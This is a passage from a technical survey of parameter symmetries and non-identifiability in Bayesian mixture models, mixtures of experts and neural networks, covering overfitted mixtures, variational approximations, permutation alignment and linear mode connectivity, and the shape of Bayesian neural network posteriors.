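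This failure occurred because the runs were too short. With two components and data that carry no information about the labels, the Gibbs sampler needs on the order of $n^2/(2\alpha)$ updates to become nearly independent of its starting point. For $n=1000$, that is 500,000 updates at $\alpha=1$ and 5 million at $\alpha=0.1$. A scaling argument for the same case suggests that the new sampler needs only on the order of $n$ updates. Ascolani and colleagues also proved that, for equal computation, the variance of its estimates is at most about four times that of the Gibbs sampler, so the possible loss from using it is limited.

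### Counting the occupied components

The theorem suggests a simple way to estimate the number of components from one fit, instead of comparing many models. *Clustering Multivariate Data using Factor Analytic Bayesian Mixtures with an Unknown Number of Components* (2019) describes the method as choosing a generous number of components, running a sampler with a small $\alpha$, and counting the components that are still "alive".

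But a component whose weight tends to zero can still contain observations. A weight of $n^{-1/2}$ corresponds to $\sqrt n$ observations, or 1,000 out of a million. For the component to contain none, its weight must usually be below about $1/n$, which has prior probability of order $n^{-\alpha}$. To fit the data, the weight need only be below about $n^{-1/2}$, which has prior probability of order $n^{-\alpha/2}$. The posterior probability that a surplus component is completely empty therefore falls like the ratio of these probabilities, $n^{-\alpha/2}$.

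This decline can be extremely slow. At $\alpha=0.1$, halving the probability takes about a million times as much data, so the problem hardly matters in practice. If $\alpha=1$ is below the threshold, four times as much is enough at that value.

In *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters*, Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022) proved that for a finite mixture with surplus components and a fixed Dirichlet prior, the posterior probability of the correct number of clusters does not tend to 1 as the sample grows. A cluster here is a component that contains at least one observation. Miller and Harrison had proved the same in 2014 for Dirichlet process mixtures, which have infinitely many components.

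In the proof, one observation leaves its cluster and forms a new one. This lowers the prior probability of the grouping by a factor of at most order $n$. But about $n$ observations could be the one that leaves, so the groupings with one extra cluster together have a prior probability comparable to that of the original. The data do not rule these groupings out, because a fixed fraction of the observations each fit at least about as well alone as in their original cluster.

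The table summarises the results when the data come from a finite mixture of the assumed kind. In all three cases, the density and the distribution of the component parameters can still be estimated consistently.

| Prior | Number of clusters in the posterior | After suitable post-processing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of components, some surplus | inconsistent | consistent |
| Dirichlet process | inconsistent | consistent |
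| Prior on the number of components | consistent | not needed |

Alamichel and colleagues note that if the true components do not have the assumed shape, the estimated number of components can grow without limit, even with a prior on that number. The model keeps adding normals to approximate a shape that no finite number of them can match.

### Smaller α or post-processing

One remedy is to make $\alpha$ so small that surplus components contain no observations. van Havre, White and colleagues (2015), in *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components*, used values as low as $2^{-30}$, about $10^{-9}$, and lower still in exploratory runs. A Gibbs sampler alone cannot work with such a prior, because the probability of moving an observation into an empty component is proportional to $\alpha$. They therefore ran up to 30 chains in parallel, with values of $\alpha$ from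 30 downwards, and let neighbouring chains exchange states. Chains with a large $\alpha$ move easily between configurations, and the exchanges pass these configurations to chains with a small $\alpha$.

An extremely small $\alpha$ also penalises true components. Each additional occupied component multiplies the prior probability by about $\alpha$. At $\alpha=2^{-30}$, a true component must raise the log-likelihood by about 21 to compensate. This penalty does not grow with $n$, so a large sample overcomes it, but in a small sample the method can miss real groups.

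Another remedy is to keep a moderate $\alpha$ and correct the count afterwards. If $\alpha<d/2$, the theorem guarantees that surplus weights fall below a limit such as $n^{-0.4}$ while true weights stay fixed, so counting only components with weights above this limit is consistent. With 10,000 observations, however, the limit is 0.025, so the count would leave out a real group that makes up 2% of the population.

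In *On posterior contraction of parameters and interpretability in Bayesian mixture modeling* (2019), Guha, Ho and Nguyen proposed Merge-Truncate-Merge, a procedure that also handles duplicates. For each posterior draw, it merges components with nearby parameters, removes those with too little weight and gives their weight to the nearest remaining component. It recovers the correct number of components with probability tending to 1 if the user sets its distance and weight limits according to how fast the posterior converges. Alamichel and colleagues extended this result from Dirichlet process mixtures to finite mixtures with surplus components.

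The convergence rate makes these limits hard to choose. For one-dimensional normals under a Dirichlet process, the guaranteed rate is $(\log n)^{-1/2}$, the very slow rate found earlier for mixtures with no bound on the number of components. The theory also does not specify the constant in front of the rate.

The opposite approach prevents components from emptying, so that only duplicates need to be merged. Manole and Khalili (2020), in *Estimating the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Models via the Group-Sort-Fuse Procedure*, maximise a likelihood with two penalties, one that keeps all weights away from zero and one that makes nearby components coincide exactly. They point out that merging alone would not be enough for a Dirichlet process posterior, because it can contain components with vanishing weight that are far from every true one.

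### Variational Bayes

Sampling is slow for large datasets, so many users approximate the posterior by variational Bayes. This method searches a family of simpler distributions for the one that maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO) on the log marginal likelihood. For mixtures, the usual family treats the assignment of observations to components as independent of the component parameters.

In *Estimating the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Models via Variational Approximation*, Wang and Yang (2024) proved that this simplification changes the threshold. In the exact posterior, observations can move between two nearly identical components while the components' parameters adjust. The approximation cannot represent these joint changes. It estimates each occupied component as if the assignments were known, so a duplicate adds the same penalty as a regular component with $d$ parameters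 and a weight. The table gives the amount each surplus component adds to the coefficient of $\log n$.

| | Component empties | Component keeps weight | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact posterior | $\alpha/2$ | $d/4$ | $\alpha=d/2$ |
| Variational approximation | $\alpha$ | $(d+1)/2$ | $\alpha=(d+1)/2$ |

For normals in one dimension with known variance, the threshold on $\alpha$ is $\tfrac12$ for the exact posterior and 1 for the variational approximation. At $\alpha=0.75$, the exact posterior therefore keeps both components, but the approximation empties one. Someone who treated the variational result as the exact posterior would be too confident that the second component is absent.

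When $\alpha$ is below its threshold, the variational approximation also empties surplus components more completely, leaving each a weight of order $1/n$ up to logarithmic factors. Wang and Yang fitted a mixture of five normals with known covariance to five-dimensional data from a mixture of two. With 1,000 observations, the surplus weights were about 0.0005 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.001 for $\alpha=1$. These match $\alpha/n$, the weight a component with no observations gets from the prior alone. Results varied most at the threshold, $\alpha=3$.

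Emptying also improves the estimates of the true components, which then converge at nearly the rate $n^{-1/2}$ instead of $n^{-1/4}$. In the same experiment with $\alpha=1$, the average transport distance between the estimated and true parameters fell from 0.149 to 0.045 as the sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000. This drop is close to the factor of $\sqrt{10}$ expected at the faster rate.

Although the ELBO has a different coefficient from the exact marginal likelihood, it can select the number of components. Wang and Yang proved that the number with the highest ELBO is correct with probability tending to 1 if the parameters are bounded and an upper limit on the number of components is known. In a test with five components in ten dimensions and 100 observations, choosing the highest ELBO gave the right number in more than 65% of datasets, compared with 33% for BIC. A very small $\alpha$ again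 led to too few components, and values between 0.5 and 1 worked best in a separate test.

The number of components is harder to interpret on real data. Wang and Yang applied the method to gene activity in 26,794 cells of five known types, and it selected ten components. They interpret the extra components as subgroups within cell types. But a cell type whose measurements are not normally distributed would also need several components, even if it had no subgroups.

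### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture of experts, each expert predicts the output from an input, and a gate uses the same input to set each expert's weight. In *On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Bariletto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied Bayesian versions in which, for input $x$, expert $j$ predicts a normal distribution and has weight proportional to $\exp(\alpha_{0j}+\alpha_{1j}\cdot x)$.

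This gate has a continuous symmetry even without surplus experts. Adding the same constant to every $\alpha_{0j}$, or the same vector to every $\alpha_{1j}$, leaves all the weights unchanged. Fixing $\alpha_{0j}$ and $\alpha_{1j}$ at zero for one expert removes it.

The theory assumes bounded parameters and inputs, so every expert keeps a positive weight for every input. The weight of a surplus expert therefore cannot shrink to zero, and the expert has to duplicate a true one. The predicted distribution still converges at the rate $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, but the parameters of duplicated experts converge only at $(\log n/n)^{1/4}$, even for suitable nonlinear experts. The parameters of true experts matched by a single fitted expert converge at the faster rate.

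Linear experts do worse because a change in the slope has the same effect as a joint change in the gate and the intercept. A free variance allows the same kind of cancellation in normal mixtures. Nguyen and others had earlier found rates of $(\log n/n)^{1/8}$ when two fitted experts share one true linear expert, and $(\log n/n)^{1/12}$ when three do.

A prior on the number of experts can avoid these slow rates by letting the posterior find the correct number. Bariletto and colleagues proved that this happens for all true parameters except a set with prior probability zero. The proof does not identify this set, so one generally cannot check whether a particular true model belongs to it.

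They also tested selection by the ELBO, which has not been proved consistent for this model. With 500 observations, it chose the right number in all 100 datasets that needed one expert, in 76% of those that needed two, and in 73% of those that needed three. With more sharply separated experts, the last two figures rose to 84% and 78%. Every error was an overestimate. The process that generated the data assigned each input to a single expert instead of weighting the experts smoothly, so the fitted model did not contain the true distribution.

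## From 2018: experiments that remove or align weight symmetries

The theory of plateaus describes small networks, most with a single hidden layer. To find out whether symmetry also matters in deep networks, researchers have removed or compensated for it and measured the effect. Most of these interventions also change something else, such as the size of the gradients or the number of trainable weights, so it is often unclear how much of the effect comes from symmetry.

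### Skip connections

Skip connections, the shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, made it practical to train very deep networks. Orhan and Pitkow (2017) offered a new explanation in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, presented at a conference in 2018. They proposed that the connections keep the weights away from singular settings, which arise in a plain network when a hidden unit becomes inactive, two units become identical, or several become linearly dependent. With skip connections, each unit also receives its own fixed input from the layer below, so it can stay active and distinct even if its trainable weights are zero or match those of another unit.

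Orhan and Pitkow trained fully connected networks with 20 hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images. Some networks had no skip connections, some had them between neighbouring layers, and some had them from every earlier layer. Networks with more skip connections learned faster. Early in training, the matrix of second derivatives of their loss also had fewer near-zero eigenvalues, which means the loss had fewer flat directions.

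This comparison does not isolate symmetry. In a plain deep network, gradients shrink on their way back from the output, so the early layers hardly learn. Skip connections prevent this as well. Orhan and Pitkow therefore ran several controls:

- They subtracted the identity matrix from the initial weights, which counteracts the skip connections at the start of training. Performance fell only slightly, so a better starting point is not the main benefit.
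- They removed the skip connections and instead pulled each bias towards its own random target. This improved training, whereas pulling all biases towards zero did not. Early gradients were almost the same as in the plain network, so vanishing gradients cannot explain the gain. However, the targets could also have a positive average, which keeps more units active.
- They replaced the identity with other fixed matrices. Training got worse as the skip inputs of different units became more alike, even when gradients did not vanish. But similar skip inputs also transmit some directions of the previous layer's signal only weakly.
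- They trained 100 plain networks that differed only in their random seeds. The 10 worst had smaller and more similar incoming weights than the 10 best. The architecture was constant here, but poor training could be the cause of the similarity instead of its result.

Together, the controls make it likely that singularities slow the training of deep networks, but not that they are the main obstacle. The network with random bias targets still trained much worse than the one with skip connections. Orhan and Pitkow mention "shattered gradients", a loss of spatial structure in the gradients of deep nonlinear networks, as a separate problem that skip connections may reduce, but they leave open how much each problem contributes.

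Ordinary skip connections also leave some relabelling possible. The plain 20-layer network has $(128!)^{20}$ relabelled copies, about $10^{4312}$. Identity skip connections require the units in every layer to be reordered in the same way, which reduces the number of copies to $128!$, about $4\times10^{215}$.

### Aligning two trained networks

Another approach leaves the architecture and the training unchanged. It takes two networks trained from different random starts, with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, and measures the loss $L$ along the straight line between them. The loss barrier is

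$$\max_{0\le t\le1}L\big((1-t)w_A+t\,w_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(w_A)+L(w_B)\big).$$

Networks with no barrier between them are called linearly connected. Independently trained networks usually have a high barrier between them, and relabelling units alone can create one. Suppose two students have both learned Saad and Solla's two-unit teacher perfectly, but with their units in opposite order. Halfway between the students, both units have the weights $(b_1+b_2)/2$, so they are identical, as on the plateau, and the error is 0.020 instead of 0. Swapping the units of one student removes the barrier.

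Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that solutions found by stochastic gradient descent will likely have no barrier between them once we permute the hidden units suitably. Their extensive experiments did not refute the conjecture. According to *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023), Entezari and colleagues also proved a version of it for networks with one hidden layer at random initialisation.

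Finding the right permutation is difficult, since even a network with three layers of 512 units has about $10^{3498}$ of them. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) proposed three methods. Activation matching runs the same data through both networks and pairs the units that respond most similarly. Weight matching looks for the permutation that brings the two networks' weights closest together. No known algorithm does this efficiently for deep networks, because reordering one layer also reorders the inputs of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore improved the permutation one layer at a time, which took seconds to minutes and needed no data. The third method searches for a permutation that lowers the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. It gave the best results but needed far more computation.

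These methods gave the first pair of independently trained ResNets, the standard image classifiers with skip connections, with no barrier between them on CIFAR-10. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, alignment lowered the barrier but did not remove it.

Alignment isolates the effect of relabelling better than any other experiment here. The permuted network computes the same function, so any fall in the barrier must come from reordering the units. A barrier that remains is harder to interpret, because the search may have missed the best permutation.

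### Where alignment fails

Ainsworth and colleagues reported that thin networks still had barriers after alignment, and that barriers between aligned networks disappeared only gradually during training. They also constructed a pair of good solutions that no permutation connects. Gradient descent did not produce this pair, so it does not refute the conjecture, but it shows that connectivity depends on how training selects solutions as well as on the architecture's symmetries.

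Later tests were less favourable. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) reports a much larger loss of performance after merging than the original paper did. Width is part of the explanation. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer that learn from a teacher. As the width grew, the barrier after alignment fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent.

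Connecting pairs of networks also does not show that all solutions lie in one valley after relabelling. That would require a single permutation of each network that works for all the others. If one permutation aligns network B with A and another aligns C with A, the permuted B and C may still have a barrier between them. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that the existing evidence supports connectivity only for pairs. In the paper's own experiments, barriers among three networks fell as width increased, which is some evidence that such permutations exist for wide networks.

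In a two-layer linear network with square, invertible weight matrices, any two zero-loss solutions differ by an invertible matrix $g$ between the layers. If $g$ has a negative determinant, no continuous path of solutions joins the two, because the determinant would have to pass through zero. Swapping two hidden units in one of the solutions reverses the sign of the determinant and so makes a path possible. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses this to prove that all solutions are connected up to permutation, also in deeper linear networks. The paths can be curved, however, so the theorem does not imply that the loss barrier on the straight line between two solutions is zero.

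### Networks with fewer symmetries

If relabelling causes the barriers, networks without this symmetry should need no alignment. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, built two kinds of such networks. In one, they fixed some of each unit's incoming weights at random values, in positions that differed between units. In the other, they replaced the activation function with one that multiplies each unit's input by a gate that depends on a fixed random mixture of all the units in the layer. Any two networks they compared had the same fixed values.

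The table gives the barrier in test loss, measured at the midpoint. The graph network classifies research papers by their citations and content.

| Network and data | Standard | Standard, aligned | Mixed activation | Fixed weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.19 | about 0 | 0.12 | about 0 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, 8 times as wide | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
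| Graph network | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Networks with fixed weights had lower barriers than aligned standard networks, although their trained weights were not consistently closer together. The training loss also fell steadily along the straight line from the initial to the trained weights in all 300 ResNets with fixed weights, but in only 26% of standard ones.

Removing symmetries did not speed up ordinary training. Standard ResNets needed 11 epochs (passes through the data) to reach 70% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the most asymmetric ones needed up to 72. In another experiment with 10,000 networks of each kind, average test accuracy was 73.8% for standard ResNets and 64.0% for those with some weights held fixed.

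Bayesian training usually benefited. Lim and colleagues approximated the posterior over the weights by a single Gaussian, which can cover only one of the many relabelled copies. On CIFAR-10, a standard fully connected network with 16 layers reached 13.5% accuracy, barely above chance, while the version with fixed weights reached 55.2%. With 8 layers, the accuracies were 56.4% and 57.1%. The 8-layer network also has an enormous number of relabelled copies, so the 16-layer network probably failed more because deep plain networks are hard to train than because of its symmetries. Gains for ResNets ranged from zero to about two percentage points.

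These experiments do not isolate symmetry. Fixing weights also leaves fewer to train, and the method worked well only when the fixed weights were much larger than typical initial weights. Lim and colleagues also trained a second network to predict a classifier's accuracy from its weights. Predictors that ignore the order of the units cannot benefit from removing relabelling, but they too did better on classifiers with fixed weights, which points to another cause. For one of them, $R^2$ rose from 0.86 to 0.94.

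### Preventing collapse

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, broke symmetry with much less change to the network. They were concerned with collapse, in which units become identical or inactive and the network loses capacity. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, encourages collapse because replacing two units' differing weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ with their average lowers the sum of squares.

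Their method, called syre, pulls the weights towards a fixed random point close to zero instead of zero itself:

$$L(w)+\gamma\,|w+\theta_0|^2.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the weight decay and $\theta_0$ is a small random vector. Let $\delta=w_1-w_2$, and let $\delta_0$ be the corresponding difference in $\theta_0$. When $\delta=0$, the two units receive equal updates from $L$, as in Saad and Solla's network, but the new penalty contributes a gradient of $\gamma\delta_0$, which pushes them apart. Ziyin and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this penalty removes every discrete reflection symmetry from the training objective, including unknown ones. Swapping two units is such a reflection, since it reverses the sign of $\delta$ and leaves $w_1+w_2$ unchanged.

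They first trained networks on MNIST that started with some hidden units identical. The more identical units there were, the higher the loss at which ordinary training got stuck, while syre reached the same loss from every start. Both methods used the same architecture and starting weights, so this is good evidence that symmetry caused ordinary training to get stuck. But random initialisation almost never produces identical units. When a ResNet was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard task, a small $\theta_0$ made no significant difference to accuracy.

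The benefits appeared in settings where collapse is common. A network trained on ten tasks in succession gradually lost accuracy on new tasks without syre, but maintained similar accuracy with it. In self-supervised learning, which trains on unlabelled images, the last layer often gives worse features than the one before it. A simple classifier for CIFAR-100 reached 46.8% accuracy with features from the earlier layer and 22.2% with those from the last. Applying syre to the last layers raised the second figure to about 32%. Ziyin and colleagues attribute about half of the gap to symmetry, but this improvement closes roughly 40% of it.

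They also report that fixing weights, as Lim and colleagues did, did not prevent collapse in a regression model where each coefficient is a product $u_iw_i$. This test is weak evidence about ordinary networks because they fixed only 30% of the weights in each of the two layers, so about half of the products still had two trainable factors and kept their symmetry.

### Neuron identifiability

Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, tested whether removing relabelling symmetry is enough for linear connectivity. They used Lim and colleagues' design but set the fixed weights to zero. Each unit still had its own pattern of missing connections, so the exact symmetry was gone. But the barrier remained high on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and aligning the networks lowered it about as much as in standard networks. With large fixed weights, the barrier was low without alignment,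 although only to some degree in ResNets.

Fixing weights at zero and fixing them at large values leave the same connections trainable and remove the same exact symmetry, so the difference in connectivity must come from the size of the fixed weights.

Bürgin and colleagues explain the result in terms of whether neurons are identifiable, meaning that each one takes on the same role in every training run. Missing connections often do not ensure this. For example, a neuron that is not connected to one pixel can often recover that pixel's value from neighbouring pixels, so two neurons with different connections can still exchange roles.

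Large fixed weights make such an exchange costly. Suppose unit $i$ has a fixed weight vector $f_i$ and a trainable part, which add up to $a_i$. Reaching $a_i$ takes a trainable part of squared length $|a_i-f_i|^2$. If units $i$ and $j$ exchange roles, the total squared length increases by

$$2\,(a_i-a_j)\cdot(f_i-f_j).$$

When the fixed parts dominate, this is about $2|f_i-f_j|^2$. Training tends to favour small weights, so each unit will usually keep the role that its fixed weights let it fill with the smallest trainable weights. If all the $f_i$ are zero, units can exchange roles without any increase in weight size.

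Differences between units' fixed weights break the symmetry only if they affect the outputs on actual data. If the data vary in $k$ dimensions, the fixed weights of $m$ units act like $m$ random points in a $k$-dimensional space. Bürgin and colleagues show that the smallest distance between these points is typically of order $\sqrt k\,m^{-2/k}$ times the size of the fixed weights. When $k$ is small, some units are therefore almost interchangeable. They tested this on artificial data, using 64 hidden units and large fixed weights.

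| Dimensions of the data | $\sqrt k\,m^{-2/k}$ | Loss of accuracy at the midpoint |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.02 | 46.4 points |
| 8 | 1.0 | 15.7 points |
| 32 | 4.4 | 6.1 points |

The accuracies come from only two pairs of networks for each dimension, but the trend is large and in the predicted direction. The theory also explains why Lim and colleagues could not obtain linear connectivity by fixing the biases. Biases differ along only one dimension, so many units have almost the same bias. Different bias targets did improve training in Orhan and Pitkow's experiment. The two results are compatible because a small asymmetry can push units off a singular set, but giving them the same roles in every run requires a large one.

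Identifiability may not fully explain the low barriers. Bürgin and colleagues also prove that when fixed weights dominate, a ReLU layer's output changes almost linearly as we move from one trained network to the other, because few units switch on or off along the way. A model that is nearly linear in its weights has a nearly convex loss, and a convex loss has no barriers. This also restricts what the network can learn. In the extreme case, it can only recombine nearly random features, and it cannot approximate some functions well. The low accuracy of Lim and colleagues' asymmetric ResNets fits this account.

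### The same function with different hidden activity

Researchers often compare networks with one another, or with recordings from brains, by how similarly they respond to pairs of inputs. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show that symmetries can change this measure without changing the network's function. Let $v_j$ list the activity of hidden unit $j$ on each of $P$ inputs. The similarity matrix is then

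$$M=\sum_jv_jv_j^{\top}.$$

Relabelling does not affect the sum, but other symmetries change it. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones multiplies its term by four. Duplicating a unit and splitting the outgoing weight between the copies doubles its term. A new unit with zero outgoing weight adds a term unrelated to anything the network computes.

Theiss and colleagues illustrate this with small ReLU networks that compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Gradient descent found two families of solutions with almost uncorrelated similarity matrices. They then added a single unit from one family to a network of the other, with zero outgoing weight, and duplicated and rescaled it. This made the matrices almost perfectly correlated without changing the network's function.

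The range of possible matrices grows with width. If the $P$ inputs are in general position, as is typical when there are fewer inputs than input dimensions, a wide enough ReLU network can compute any function that ReLU networks can represent while its matrix has a correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or $-1$ with any reference matrix. This takes at most $P(P-1)/2-1$ units beyond the minimum required to compute the function, or 44 for ten inputs.

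Minimizing the sum of squared weights can remove this freedom. Suppose a ReLU unit has incoming weights of length $p$ and outgoing weights of length $q$. Its effect on the function depends on $pq$, and for a fixed product, $p^2+q^2$ is smallest when $p=q$. The unit's term in $M$ is proportional to $p^2$, which equals $pq$ at this minimum, so each unit counts in proportion to its contribution to the function. Units with zero outgoing weight disappear because their incoming weights add to the sum without affecting the function. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all settings with the smallest sum have the same similarity matrix, whatever the width.

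Because the function stays exactly fixed, these results isolate the effect of symmetry. But they cover only networks with one hidden layer, and they describe which weight settings exist, not which ones training finds. Weight decay pushes training towards the smallest total. Without it, a unit with zero outgoing weight can keep large incoming weights and distort the comparison.

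## From 2021: the posterior over the weights of a neural network

A Bayesian neural network has a posterior over its weights instead of a single trained setting, and it predicts by averaging over that posterior. If probable weight settings give different predictions, the network is uncertain about the answer. Different weights can also give the same predictions, because relabelling gives the posterior many equal copies, as it does for a mixture. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues ran an accurate sampler on large networks, which took a very large amount of computation. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) reports that the chains tended to mix better in their predictions than in their weights.

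### One copy is enough for prediction

Wiese and colleagues divided the weight space of a tanh network into equal regions, one for each combination of permutations and sign flips. If the symmetries leave the prior unchanged, as they do for independent Gaussian weights with equal variance, every region contributes the same amount to the predictive average, so one region is enough for prediction. For a single layer of 128 units, one region is one part in $1.3\times10^{254}$ of the space. The sampler can still move between regions, because each draw gives the same predictions as its counterparts in the other regions.

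The sampler does have to find all the modes that represent different functions. Wiese and colleagues suggest running many short, independent chains instead of one long chain. In their example there are three such modes, which a chain reaches with probabilities 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. By their bound, 1,274 chains are enough to reach all three with 99% probability. Far fewer are needed, because the chance that $N$ chains all miss the rarest mode is $0.92^N$, which falls below 1% at 56 chains. In practice the user has to guess the number of modes and their probabilities.

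They tested the idea on nine regression datasets with two tanh networks. One draw from each of 1,274 chains predicted at least as well as 1,274 draws from a single chain in 16 of 18 cases. These combined draws also did better than a deep ensemble, which averaged ten networks trained from different random starts. But each chain needed 1,024 warm-up steps, about 1.3 million in total, whereas a single chain warms up once. The experiment therefore does not show that many chains are better for the same amount of computation.

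### Approximations that revert to the prior

For networks, variational Bayes usually maximises the ELBO over mean-field approximations, which treat all weights as independent normal variables. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022) uses a linear model to show how non-identifiability damages this approach.

The model predicts the average of $K$ weights:

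$$y=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k+\text{noise}.$$

Any change that leaves the sum of the weights the same has no effect on the prediction. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and each weight has prior variance $K$, so that the average has prior variance 1 for every $K$. After 10 observations, the exact posterior variance of the average is 1/11, or 0.09. The mean-field approximation gives

$$\frac{1}{1+10/K},$$

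which is 0.5 for $K=10$ and 0.91 for $K=100$. The approximation has the correct mean, but with many weights its uncertainty is almost the same as before it saw any data.

In the exact posterior, the weights are negatively correlated, so their deviations cancel in the sum. Independent weights cannot reproduce this cancellation. They could still give the average the correct variance if every weight had a much narrower distribution, but then the approximation would also be narrow in the $K-1$ directions that the data do not constrain. For $K=100$, the ELBO of this narrow approximation is about 74 below the log marginal likelihood. The ELBO of the best mean-field approximation is only 3.6 below it, so maximizing the ELBO selects that approximation even though it predicts poorly. Kurle and colleagues call the extra penalty the invariance gap. They can calculate it for the linear model but have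 no efficient correction for networks.

A weight whose posterior resembles its prior is not in itself a sign of failure. With $K=100$, the exact posterior variance of each weight is 99.1, compared with 100 under the prior. Only the correlations between weights show what the model has learned. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, found the same in neural networks. They drew up to 10 million samples, and as the networks grew, the distributions of individual weights came to resemble the prior while complex correlations remained.

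Relabelling creates a different invariance gap. If the $M!$ copies are well separated, approximating only one lowers the ELBO by $\log M!$, a constant that does not affect which approximation is best. The reduction is smaller when copies overlap, so maximising the ELBO favours approximations in which units look alike. Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, found that permutation symmetry biases the approximate posterior and worsens predictions. Making the approximation symmetric under permutations gave a strictly better fit.

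### How much rescaling a Gaussian prior removes

A Gaussian prior centred on zero penalises the total squared length of the weights, so it favours scaling each ReLU unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, proved that exactly one scaling of a whole network gives the smallest total squared length. Their 392-parameter image classifiers never reached this minimum during training, even with weight decay, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior.

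The posterior does not settle on this scaling either. Take a single unit $f(x)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(bx)$ with true function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and independent standard normal priors on $a$ and $b$. Unlimited data establish that $ab=1$ but leave $\log a$ with a density proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(-\cosh(2\log a)\big).$$

The most probable scaling is $a=b=1$, but the standard deviation of $\log a$ stays at 0.43 however large the sample becomes. A fixed Gaussian prior therefore determines the scaling that minimises the penalised loss, but only narrows the range of scalings in the posterior.

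Kobialka and colleagues proved an identity that leads to the same conclusion for larger networks. In a ReLU network without biases, if every weight has prior variance $\tau^2$, the posterior means of the squared lengths of two neighbouring layers differ by $\tau^2$ times the difference in their numbers of weights. A network with five inputs, five hidden units and one output has 25 weights in its first layer and 5 in its second, so the squared lengths differ by $20\tau^2$ on average, whereas they would be equal at the balanced scaling.

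### Splitting a unit among its copies

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge, and often assume that enough data would remove it. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that uncertainty about the weights can remain even when enough data would remove uncertainty about the predictions. The analysis covers ReLU networks with $p$ inputs, one hidden layer of $M$ units, no biases and a Gaussian prior. The true function needs $M^*$ units, and no two of them have incoming weights along the same line.

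With no surplus units, Rügamer describes the posterior for unlimited data as $M!$ equal point masses, one for each permutation of the minimum-length weights $w^*$:

$$\frac{1}{M!}\sum_{\pi}\delta_{\pi w^*}.$$

All the points give the same predictions, so the predictive uncertainty about the function is zero, but the weights still vary from point to point. For $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, the variances of the six weights always add up to 1. This limit leaves out the variation from rescaling that remains under a fixed prior. The limit would be correct if the prior variance also shrank slowly as the data accumulated.

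With surplus units, several copies can share the work of one true unit. Let $\omega^*$ contain the true unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Copy $j$ then has weights

$$\omega_j=\sqrt{c_j}\,\omega^*,\qquad c_j\ge0,\quad \sum_jc_j=1.$$

The square root applies to both the incoming and outgoing weights, so copy $j$ contributes a share $c_j$ of the true unit's output. Its squared length is also $c_j$ times that of $\omega^*$. The squared lengths therefore add up to the same total for every split, so all splits have the same likelihood and the same Gaussian prior density. This condition on the weights is more restrictive than the one for splitting a unit in a tanh network, where only the output weights had to add up.

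The theorem, which Rügamer takes from Kobialka and colleagues, says that the shares of $k$ copies follow a Dirichlet distribution whose $k$ parameters all equal $\alpha=(p+1)/2$. In the proof, a weight vector with $p+1$ entries has length $r$ relative to $\omega^*$, and the volume available at that length grows like $r^p$. Changing from $r$ to $c=r^2$ turns this into a density proportional to

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k}c_j^{(p+1)/2-1}.$$

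For $p=5$ and two copies, $\alpha=3$ and the density of one share is $30c^2(1-c)^2$. The mean share is 1/2 and the variance is

$$\frac{k-1}{k^2(k\alpha+1)}=\frac{1}{4\times7}=\frac1{28},$$

so the standard deviation is 0.19. One of the two copies has less than a tenth of the work with probability 1.7%. A copy's weights are on average 0.69 times the true unit's weights, with a standard deviation of 0.14 times those weights.

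Adding copies spreads this variation over more weights without removing it. For $p=5$, the total variance of the weights in a group is 4% of the squared length of $\omega^*$ with two copies and approaches 8% as the number of copies grows. The theorem assumes that each copy stays assigned to the same true unit. A copy can change its assignment only if its share passes through zero.

### Five true units and up to forty fitted ones

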